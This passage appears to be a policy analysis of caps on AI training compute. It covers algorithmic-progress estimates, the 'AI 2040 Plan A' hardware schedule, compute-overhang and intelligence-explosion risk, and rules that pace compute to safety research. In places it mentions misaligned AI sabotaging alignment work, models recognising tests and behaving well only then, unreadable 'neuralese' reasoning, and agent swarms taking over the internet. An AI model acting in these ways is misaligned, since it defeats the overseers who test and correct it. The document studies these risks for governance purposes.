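Ho and colleagues estimated a by separating the effect of compute from that of better methods. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the methods are the same and only compute differs, so they could estimate how much compute alone contributes to ability. They then subtracted this contribution from the progress of the best models. The remainder was equivalent to a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of Llama generation. The first two give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust.

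Many other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about 3 and 4, including one by Amodei. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at 1.6 when training data and model size stay fixed.

Some estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a personal best guess of 10× per year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× by tracking the smallest training run that matches an earlier model's ability.

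| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Growth factor for 2040 | Largest permitted run at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 2.8×10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4×10^22 FLOP |
| 6 | 0.26 | 2.6×10^18 FLOP |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2×10^15 FLOP |

The disagreement is partly about what to count. The estimate of 1.6 excludes better training data, which Ho suspects has contributed more than better algorithms. A cap meant to delay an ability has to account for better data, because developers can use it to reach the ability sooner.

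Catch-up rates such as MIRI's are probably too high to use for a cap. They seem suitable because the smallest run that produces a dangerous ability is the one that matters, but developers often catch up by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This method doesn't work if the cap has prevented anyone from training the larger model.

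An error in *a* is far more serious than an error in the target. If a regulator assumes that *a* is 3 when it is actually 6, the limit for the end of 2040 will be about 16,000 times too high, whereas a tenfold error in the target makes the limit wrong by a factor of ten.

The results for large values of a also suggest that the formula breaks down over long periods. At a = 6, the largest permitted run in 2040 would use a seventh of the compute that trained OpenAI's first GPT model. A single A100 at full speed could complete it in less than two and a half hours. No inspector could enforce such a limit, and it is hard to believe that such a small run could ever produce an ability that now takes 2×10^29 FLOP.

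### Gains that depend on scale

Training methods may improve much less when runs stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods to see where the gains came from. Most of the changes they tested helped about equally at every size, and together these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

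The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one, and to 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text added another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale.

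Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Those two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of new ideas therefore came from developers training larger models, which gained more from a few old ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal limits, may also substantially slow progress in methods.

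Forethought used an earlier version of these results to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. Efficiency actually doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, as compute grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown by a factor of 1.9 a year. Almost all of that slower improvement would have come from the invention of the transformer.

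If methods improve by a factor of 1.9 a year (a = 1.9), the permitted growth factor for a 2040 target is 0.81 instead of 0.51. The largest permitted run still shrinks, but only to about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4. For a 2035 target the factor is 1.03, so the limit could stay roughly where it is. If the regulator instead lets plain compute grow by a factor of 1.53 a year, developers reach the ability in the summer of 2032. Without a cap, at the faster rate, they would reach it in early 2029. The cap would therefore delay the ability by up to about three and a half years, twice the delay calculated with a = 3.

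A shrinking limit would probably also need to shrink less than the formula implies, because smaller runs lose some of the gains that depend on scale. A model trained with 4×10^22 FLOP would benefit less from new methods than one trained with 2×10^29 FLOP.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they extrapolated from runs of under 10^18 FLOP to more than 10^22. They did not test better data or the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho points out that AI abilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 on no more than 10^26 FLOP are similar evidence. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*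 found that the most effective methods of the Chinese developer DeepSeek work best at large scale, even though DeepSeek had relatively little hardware.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that current estimates need only a small correction. AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous one, and compute grows only a few-fold in between, so scale can't inflate the result much. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and the next with 3×10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. When the company tests the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. At a = 2.5, the 2040 factor would be 0.61, not much better than 0.51. Companies could settle the question by publishing both measures of the gain.

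The two views imply very different effects from a cap. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, abilities would still rise by 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. A cap of 1.53 on the yearly growth factor would slow the rise from 0.55 units a year to about 0.37, a cut of one third. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, where better methods depend on compute for experiments, the same cap on all research compute would slow progress by more than 70%. The actual slowdown is probably between the two, and a cap on single runs alone would be closer to the one-third cut.

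It may also move towards the first figure as AI systems take over more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from a November assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected, and that the effect was growing faster. If so, a value of *a* measured in 2025 could be too low for most of a schedule that runs to 2040.

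A regulator could remeasure *a* each year and adjust the limit, but it would have trouble telling promptly whether *a* had changed. In simulations under realistic conditions, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change.

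## The compute schedule in AI 2040: Plan A

If an agreement stopped most improvements in AI methods, a regulator would not need to keep measuring how fast they improve. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026, describes such an agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China make the deal in 2029, hold back progress in AI software from about 2030 and let hardware keep growing. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project thinks it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

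"AI 2040: Plan A" is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the group behind it gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The 2040 date is not firm, because governments could extend the pause indefinitely if researchers had not learned to align the next systems by then.

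### The schedule

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, quotes the schedule from one of the scenario's supplements. In that schedule, the world's stock of AI hardware grows by a factor of roughly 5 (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.26 to 2 (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) a year from 2034 to 2040.

| Start of year | Growth since the previous row | Hardware compared with the start of 2030 |
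|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.7 OOM a year for three years | 126 times |
| 2034 | 0.7 OOM for one year | 630 times |
| 2040 | 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year for six years | 2,500 to 40,000 times |

The middle of the range for 2040 is a 10,000-fold increase. In the target-date formula, this much growth is possible only because software barely improves. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would multiply the effect of the hardware by another 59,000 over the decade.

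The first four years of the schedule are remarkably fast for a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Plan A more than doubles that rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning new hardware and using it. If that still held in the 2030s, a hundredfold increase in three years would be close to impossible. The schedule therefore depends on AI systems and robots building data centres and chip factories much faster than companies do now.

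### What the fourfold and twofold limits cover

Discussions of Plan A include two other growth limits, which apply to different things. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a passage in which the participating countries cap "total robot and compute production" at fourfold growth a year. They also confine AI-run industry to special zones that other countries can monitor. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Companies trade permits under the cap, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

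The fourfold limit applies to growth in chip production, while the schedule's fivefold growth is in the total stock of compute. If the stock has been growing fivefold a year, no chips wear out, and production can then grow only fourfold a year, growth in the stock falls to 4.2-fold in the first year and 4.05-fold in the second. If the production limit starts in 2032, as the reviewer understands it, two years of fivefold growth and two years under the limit average 0.66 OOM a year, which rounds to the schedule's 0.7.

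However, the production limit cannot explain the slow growth after 2033. For the stock to grow by only 0.2 OOM in 2034, chip production would have to fall by roughly a quarter from the year before. Governments would need a separate, much stricter rule for those years, and they would have to impose it on newly built factories.

The twofold limit comes from the interview. Rodriguez and Cox write that nations cap growth "at one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade", in a sentence about economic growth of around 85% a year. The doubling is most naturally read as a ceiling on economic growth, enforced through compute permits. Reading it as a growth factor of 2 for hardware would contradict the schedule's fivefold growth for the same years.

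### Limits on all hardware instead of single runs

None of these figures limits the size of a training run. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions (a 100-day run at 40% utilization), 5 billion H100s could perform about 1.7×10^31 FLOP, roughly 35,000 times the illustrative baseline. A little over 1% of them could complete the previous section's target run of 2×10^29 FLOP. A company could enlarge its biggest run many times over just by moving chips from other work.

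Plan A restrains AI abilities by controlling software. Companies have to publish their AI research, and the participating countries, called the Consortium, decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at nearly every task, they pause almost completely. The hardware then mostly runs more copies of permitted systems. Rodriguez and Cox describe an AI population that doubles once or twice a year.

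Growth rates also differ greatly between countries. According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the hardware before the deal, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. If the world total grows 10,000-fold in ten years, US hardware grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, China's by 2.8 and everyone else's by 2.9. Forethought worries that China would be in a much stronger position than today if the deal then collapsed and a race began.

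### Reasons to grow through hardware

The first argument for this arrangement is that governments could inspect computing power. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. New algorithms are much harder to contain than chips, because a secret project can copy them.

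With more hardware, companies can also choose safer designs that use compute less efficiently. Many current models reason in ordinary text before they answer, and a person can check that text for signs of trouble. A more efficient system might reason in internal number patterns that nobody can read, often called neuralese. Forethought accepts that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller ones with neuralese, and calls this "a big deal". The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Hardware growth would make up for that loss in 17 months at 0.7 OOM a year, or in five years at 0.2 OOM a year.

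Kokotajlo's main hope for alignment also requires a lot of hardware. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. This argument depends heavily on the AIs being trustworthy, since misaligned systems could sabotage the work, and more copies of them would make this worse.

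Another reason is political. In the scenario, every American receives a $45,000 dividend in 2032, funded by the growing economy. The reviewer expects this to make Plan A easier to sustain than Plan S, the scenario's alternative of an almost complete pause.

### If the deal fails

Forethought compares the growing stock of hardware to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits at the gates. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. These systems need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, so the process goes faster when there is more hardware. Forethought takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If hardware has grown by a factor K, then

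speed-up = 5^(log10 K)

Hardware grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033, which would make an intelligence explosion 5², or 25, times faster than in 2030. It grows about another hundredfold by 2040, which raises the speedup to 5⁴, or 625, rounded by Forethought to 600. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

The speed-up in 2040 depends heavily on the growth rate after 2033. It is about 240 times at 0.1 OOM a year and about 1,600 times at 0.3 OOM a year. It depends even more on the estimate that ten times as much compute multiplies the speed by five. If the speed only tripled, the speed-up would be 9 times in 2033 and 81 times in 2040, and if it only doubled, 4 times and 16 times.

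A faster explosion also makes the deal less stable. If a rival could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected cheating would be tempted to move first. More companies and countries would have enough hardware to try to reach superintelligence. They would also have a list of powerful methods that the Consortium had banned, which a cheater could use immediately.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous it would be to have no deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the risk. If the risk without a deal were 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra hardware could make one possible.

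The objection applies well beyond Plan A. Chip supply now grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would also compound to nearly 10,000-fold over ten years. A cap on single training runs, however strict, would leave this compute overhang in place and would lack Plan A's arrangements for removing it.

### Replies to the objection

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that 600 is far too high because compute cannot shorten every step. For example, more chips do not speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. Suppose such steps take up a tenth of a year-long explosion, and hardware speeds up everything else by Forethought's factors.

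| Share of the year that compute cannot shorten | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Forethought's figures) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

This reply seems right about 2040 but matters less for 2033. The estimate of five for a tenfold increase may already include some waiting, since it is less than ten, but applying it four times in a row assumes that waiting never becomes the main obstacle. Even so, seven weeks is little time to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out.

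The reviewer argues that the danger of an intelligence explosion depends on how much people know about alignment when it begins, and that this knowledge would have grown during the pause. The reviewer adds that developers and their AI systems would have some choice about how fast to go. Both points are fair, but neither is decisive. Kokotajlo expects several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, and thinks developers may have to halt and reassess after some of them. What they had learned about older systems might not apply to the new ones, and in an explosion lasting a few weeks they would have little time to find out. A government that feared defeat would also be unlikely to go slowly.

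The person who wrote Forethought's critique had already raised this problem with the AI Futures Project in comments on a draft. The project's answer is to make the growth reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a failed deal could leave the world with one or two orders of magnitude more compute, and that he wants the new data centres destroyed if that happens. His figure matches the schedule for 2033, but by 2040 the schedule reaches four orders of magnitude.

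The scenario calls this plan mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending encrypted messages. Both countries keep as much hardware in storage as they had before the deal, so that losing the data centres would return them roughly to where they started.

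Governments would have to destroy nearly all of the hardware. If 1% of the 2040 hardware survived, the world would still have a hundred times as much as in 2030, and an explosion would still be 25 times as fast. Forethought adds that governments would have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought's greatest doubt is whether anyone would actually destroy the data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. If the United States broke the deal, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own in return. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

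### Growing through software instead

One alternative is to stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum announcement, who had worked on the scenario's website, proposed something close to this and guessed that tight limits on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Another commenter noted that a sudden breakthrough in methods would then do less damage, because there would be fewer chips to run it on.

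Forethought leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If unreadable reasoning turned out to be too dangerous, governments could permit more hardware later. If they began with hardware and then found they could not detect violations quickly, they would have to persuade companies to give up very valuable data centres.

The comparison leaves out one way in which software is harder to reverse, which is that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Forethought does recognise that software would leak to secret projects, and suggests better security and favouring methods that only work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a project with few chips would gain much less from such methods.

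Freezing hardware would not stop progress either. Forethought earlier estimated that efficiency would have improved about 1.9-fold a year with a constant, small amount of compute. Over ten years, that is a 600-fold gain. This is well below Plan A's 10,000-fold growth in hardware, but efficiency gains would still need their own limit.

### Whether the factor should fall over time

Plan A's growth factor drops from 5 to somewhere between 1.26 and 2. A constant factor of 2.5 would produce the same 10,000-fold growth by 2040, but with much less hardware in the middle years. At the start of 2034, there would be about 40 times the 2030 level instead of 630 times. If the deal broke down then, an explosion would be 13 times as fast instead of 91, by Forethought's arithmetic. The constant factor is better if the main worry is that the deal will fail early.

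An argument that the AI Futures Project made in August 2026 favours a growth factor that falls over time. The argument was about rules that limit AI research to a constant percentage of a company's compute. Such a rule gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak, but the group thinks extra time is worth more later. Later systems are more dangerous, so rushing does more harm, and more capable, so they can help with alignment and governance.

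The same reasoning applies to a cap on training runs. Suppose that systems become really useful for safety research at ten times the baseline compute and dangerous at a hundred times. A cap that grows by a constant factor of 1.58 a year reaches these levels after five and ten years, which leaves five years of work with useful systems. If the cap instead grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at first, it reaches the useful level after two and a half years. The yearly factor can then drop to 1.36 and the cap will still take until year ten to reach the dangerous level, which leaves seven and a half years of work with useful systems.

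The gain disappears if the dangerous size is smaller than the government thought.

| Size that proves dangerous | Reached under a constant 1.58 | Reached under 2.5, then 1.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 30 times | 7.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 times | 10 years | 10 years |

A government that chooses a falling factor is therefore betting that the early growth is safe. This makes sense if it is fairly confident that the next tenfold increase is safe and worried about the one after it. A government that has no idea where the danger begins has less reason to allow fast growth early on.

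Another reason to spend time at lower levels, according to the AI Futures Project, is that faster early progress also helps whoever steals the models if companies cannot protect them. In November, however, Dean and Larsen of the same group proposed a constant limit, which would hold research on stronger models to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year and want governments to use that year to set up something like Plan A.

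A factor that falls on a fixed timetable is also hard to sustain politically. The government that signs the treaty is in office while the limits are loose, and later governments have to impose the strict ones, when restraint costs the economy much more. In Plan A the factor falls in 2034, five years after the deal, and the United States will have held at least one presidential election by then.

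## The pace of safety research

A timetable such as Plan A's sets the date when growth has to slow years in advance. Compute could instead grow only as fast as researchers learn to make the resulting models safe. Amodei (2026) argued for the general idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

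Amodei attached no growth factor to this, but the target-date formula supplies one. Suppose developers would reach the critical level in N years without a cap, their compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by a each year. Gaining d extra years then requires

g = (4.5 × a)^(N/(N + d)) / a

| Time to the critical level without a cap | Extra time | Growth factor if methods stand still (a = 1) | Growth factor if a = 3 |
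|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | One year | 2.73 | 1.89 |
| Two years | Two years | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| One year | One year | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| One year | Two years | 1.65 | 0.79 |

Amodei's own fears fit the one-year rows better. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those in the incident OpenAI disclosed in July could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

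The extra year or two in the formula is an assumption. If safety research needs five more years, all of these factors are too high. Three rules are meant to derive the factor from the research itself.

### Matching growth rates

The simplest rule sets g, the permitted yearly growth factor, equal to the yearly growth factor of the safety field. If the number of safety researchers grows by 20% a year, the compute limit for the largest training run also grows by 20% a year, so g is 1.2.

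*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the organisations working on AI safety and estimates how many full-time staff each has. It estimates a total of about 1,100 people in 2025, with 600 doing technical research and 500 working on policy and other non-technical questions. Its estimate for 2022 is 400, including 300 technical researchers. Some of the increase may come from finding more organisations.

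The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to count the papers about safety in a large collection of AI research. In 2024 it reported that their number had risen by 315% between 2017 and 2022. Funding is harder to add up because most AI companies, unlike charities, do not publish what they spend on safety.

| What grows | Growth factor (g) | Growth of the largest permitted run over ten years |
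|---|---|---|
| Illustrative field, 20% a year | 1.20 | 6 times |
| Technical safety researchers, 2022 to 2025 | 1.26 | 10 times |
| Safety papers, 2017 to 2022 | 1.33 | 17 times |
| All safety staff, 2022 to 2025 | 1.40 | 29 times |

However, people and arithmetic operations have no common unit, so there is no reason why equal percentage growth in both should keep anyone safe. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the field. If a field of ten people hired five more, the rule would permit a factor of 1.5, but if a field of 10,000 hired 1,000, it would permit only 1.1. If the field became large enough for its task and stopped hiring, the largest runs would have to stop growing too.

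A defender could repair the rule by stating how many researchers a model of a given size requires. Suppose the number rises with compute to the power α. If the field grows by a factor of n a year, the permitted factor is

g = n^(1/α)

If n is 1.2, the permitted yearly growth factor is 1.44 when α is 0.5 and 2.07 when α is 0.25. Letting compute grow at the same rate as the number of researchers is correct only when α is 1, meaning that a run ten times as large needs ten times as many researchers.

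Nobody has measured α, but it can be estimated on the optimistic assumption that safety research has kept up with compute. At Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth per year, the largest training runs grew about 125-fold in the three years in which the number of technical safety researchers doubled. Under that assumption, α is about 0.14, so a tenfold increase in compute would require only about 40% more researchers.

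### Dividing yearly output by the work needed

It makes more sense to measure both sides in the same unit. Let r be the amount of useful safety research that people complete each year, and w the amount they need to complete before compute can safely grow tenfold. Then

log10 g = r/w

The unit could be a solved problem or a year's work by a competent team, as long as r and w use the same one. In the table, r is 100.

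| Work needed per tenfold increase (w) | Time per tenfold increase | Growth factor (g) | Largest permitted run after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 years | 3.16 | 1.6×10^29 FLOP |
| 400 | 4 years | 1.78 | 9×10^27 FLOP |
| 800 | 8 years | 1.33 | 2.1×10^27 FLOP |
| 1,600 | 16 years | 1.15 | 1.0×10^27 FLOP |

These values of w give nearly every factor that the other anchors produce, so until someone measures w, negotiators can use it to justify whichever factor they already prefer. A w of about 310 gives 2.12, which is half of a 4.5-fold trend on a log scale. A w of 500 gives Nardo's 1.58, and about 770 gives the 1.35 of constant spending.

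The rule does treat the growth of the field sensibly, because the permitted factor rises only if the field grows faster than its workload. If w is 800 and r grows by 20% a year from 100, the factor rises from 1.33 in the first year to 4.4 in the tenth. If each tenfold increase in compute also gets harder to make safe, so that w grows by 20% a year as well, the factor stays at 1.33.

The formula assumes that research has kept up so far. If the field is already 300 units behind at the baseline, compute has to stay flat for three years before the formula applies. The formula also assumes that two teams finish the work in half the time one would take, but some research can't be divided that way, such as an experiment that tracks how a model's behaviour changes over months of use.

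### One step at a time

A regulator who cannot estimate w could instead permit one step of a fixed size, wait for researchers to study the result, and then permit the next. If each step multiplies compute by k and developers may take one every m months, then

g = k^(12/m)

Two companies once used steps of this kind to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required them after every doubling. Neither policy set a minimum time between steps, so they give a value for k but not for m.

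Both policies used effective compute, so the table also gives the factor for plain compute, assuming that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

| Time between steps (m) | Fourfold steps: effective compute | Fourfold steps: plain compute | Twofold steps: effective compute | Twofold steps: plain compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256 | 85 | 16 | 5.3 |
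| 6 months | 16 | 5.3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 12 months | 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 24 months | 2 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 0.47 |

The waiting time affects the strictness of the cap more than the size of the step does. Lengthening the wait from six months to twelve turns a cap that would restrain nobody into one about as strict as holding spending constant.

Testing time is a poor guide to m. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on one study of how fast the company's research was going. If developers could quadruple effective compute after every study of that length, it could grow more than 600-fold a year. The wait between increases would have to include time to find out why a model misbehaves and fix it, and that work has no standard length.

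Both companies have since replaced the fixed steps. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports on its models, including some unreleased ones. This year METR reviewed the reports from February and August. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a review before the company's staff start using a model. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

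A reporting schedule based on the calendar allows more growth between reports when progress speeds up. If compute grows 4.5-fold and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 3.7-fold in six months, which is close to Anthropic's old fourfold step. If the rate of progress then doubles on a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows 13.5-fold in six months. A rule that required a test after each fourfold increase would trigger the next test after about three months.

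### Why inputs do not measure solved problems

The output rule needs a figure for r, but the obvious candidates, such as the number of staff or papers, all measure what goes into safety research rather than what it achieves. A researcher can spend a year on an idea that fails, and a paper can describe a test that works on today's models but stops working when the next generation learns to recognise it. If a treaty tied the cap to staff or papers, companies could also loosen it by giving engineers new job titles or having AI models write more papers.

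Compute spent on safety has the same weakness, and outsiders rarely see reliable figures for it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. METR planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

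Some people want the law to set a minimum share of compute that companies must use for safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies start with perhaps 5%, which is low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm, and later move to about 25%. Companies could also donate this compute to outside safety organisations.

The main difficulty is telling safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix both and companies know far more about them than a regulator does. The proposal addresses this by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used the reserved compute to build stronger models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

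However, requiring publication could make the research less relevant to a company's strongest models, because the company may not want to use its best code and methods in experiments it has to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It also considers having auditors check the work privately and estimate how much it would help the company's own models.

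The group assumes in its projections that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capabilities. In effect, a fifth of the safety compute would go to building stronger models.

A higher share would raise r only once. Suppose r is 100 at a 5% share, w is 800, and the share rises to 25%. If output grows in proportion to compute, r becomes 500 and the permitted factor rises from 1.33 to 4.2. If researchers and compute matter equally, output rises only by a factor of the square root of five, and the permitted factor becomes 1.9. In both cases the regulator would loosen the cap because companies had spent more, before anyone knew whether the spending had worked.

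Asking researchers how productive they are is not much better. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

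A regulator that could tell when a safety problem had been solved could make permission for larger training runs depend directly on solving such problems, as some proposals do. It would then have less need for a yearly growth factor.

### When AI does the research

AI could make r jump. The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research of any kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

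The published evidence for this is mostly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

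METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are still consistent with a jump at one model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the models that Anthropic kept internal are included.

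METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is a problem for a cap that counts only FLOP. Suppose that before the acceleration, compute grew 4.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold, so effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Doubling the growth rate on a logarithmic scale would raise this to about 180-fold a year. If compute still grows only 4.5-fold, methods have to improve about 40-fold a year. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old speed, they have to improve about 6.5-fold.

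This is only an illustration, since METR measured benchmark scores and not effective compute. But if the central estimate is right, effective compute would grow faster than it did before the acceleration even if the size of training runs were frozen, unless the freeze also slowed the search for better methods.

The researchers themselves have probably sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the speed-up in steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

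1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and compute is the other. If compute grows no faster, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
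3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close, although METR's criticism of surveys applies to such reports too.

If AI gave safety researchers the same tenfold gain in labour, with the same compute for experiments, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of ten, or about threefold. The next table shows what the output rule would then permit, with r set at 100 before any help from AI and w at 400 for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

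| Safety output | Growth factor (g) if methods improve 3-fold a year | Growth factor (g) if methods improve 40-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 3 times as high | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 times as high | 105 | 7.8 |

An AI that helps only safety research would loosen the cap greatly. An AI that helps both kinds of research about equally, as in the middle row of the last column, would tighten it from 0.59 to 0.14. Equal help widens any existing gap between safety research and new methods, whichever is ahead.

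There are reasons to expect AI to help capabilities research more than safety research. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and a developer who wants a higher benchmark score can see at once whether an AI's idea worked. Safety researchers often lack such a score. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Safety researchers must also be able to trust the AI that does the work.

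Davidson is not sure that the acceleration will sustain itself. He argues that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, but that such a shortage could still appear later. In that case, a cap on a developer's total compute would start to slow capabilities research again, and guaranteeing safety research a share of that compute would protect it from the shortage.

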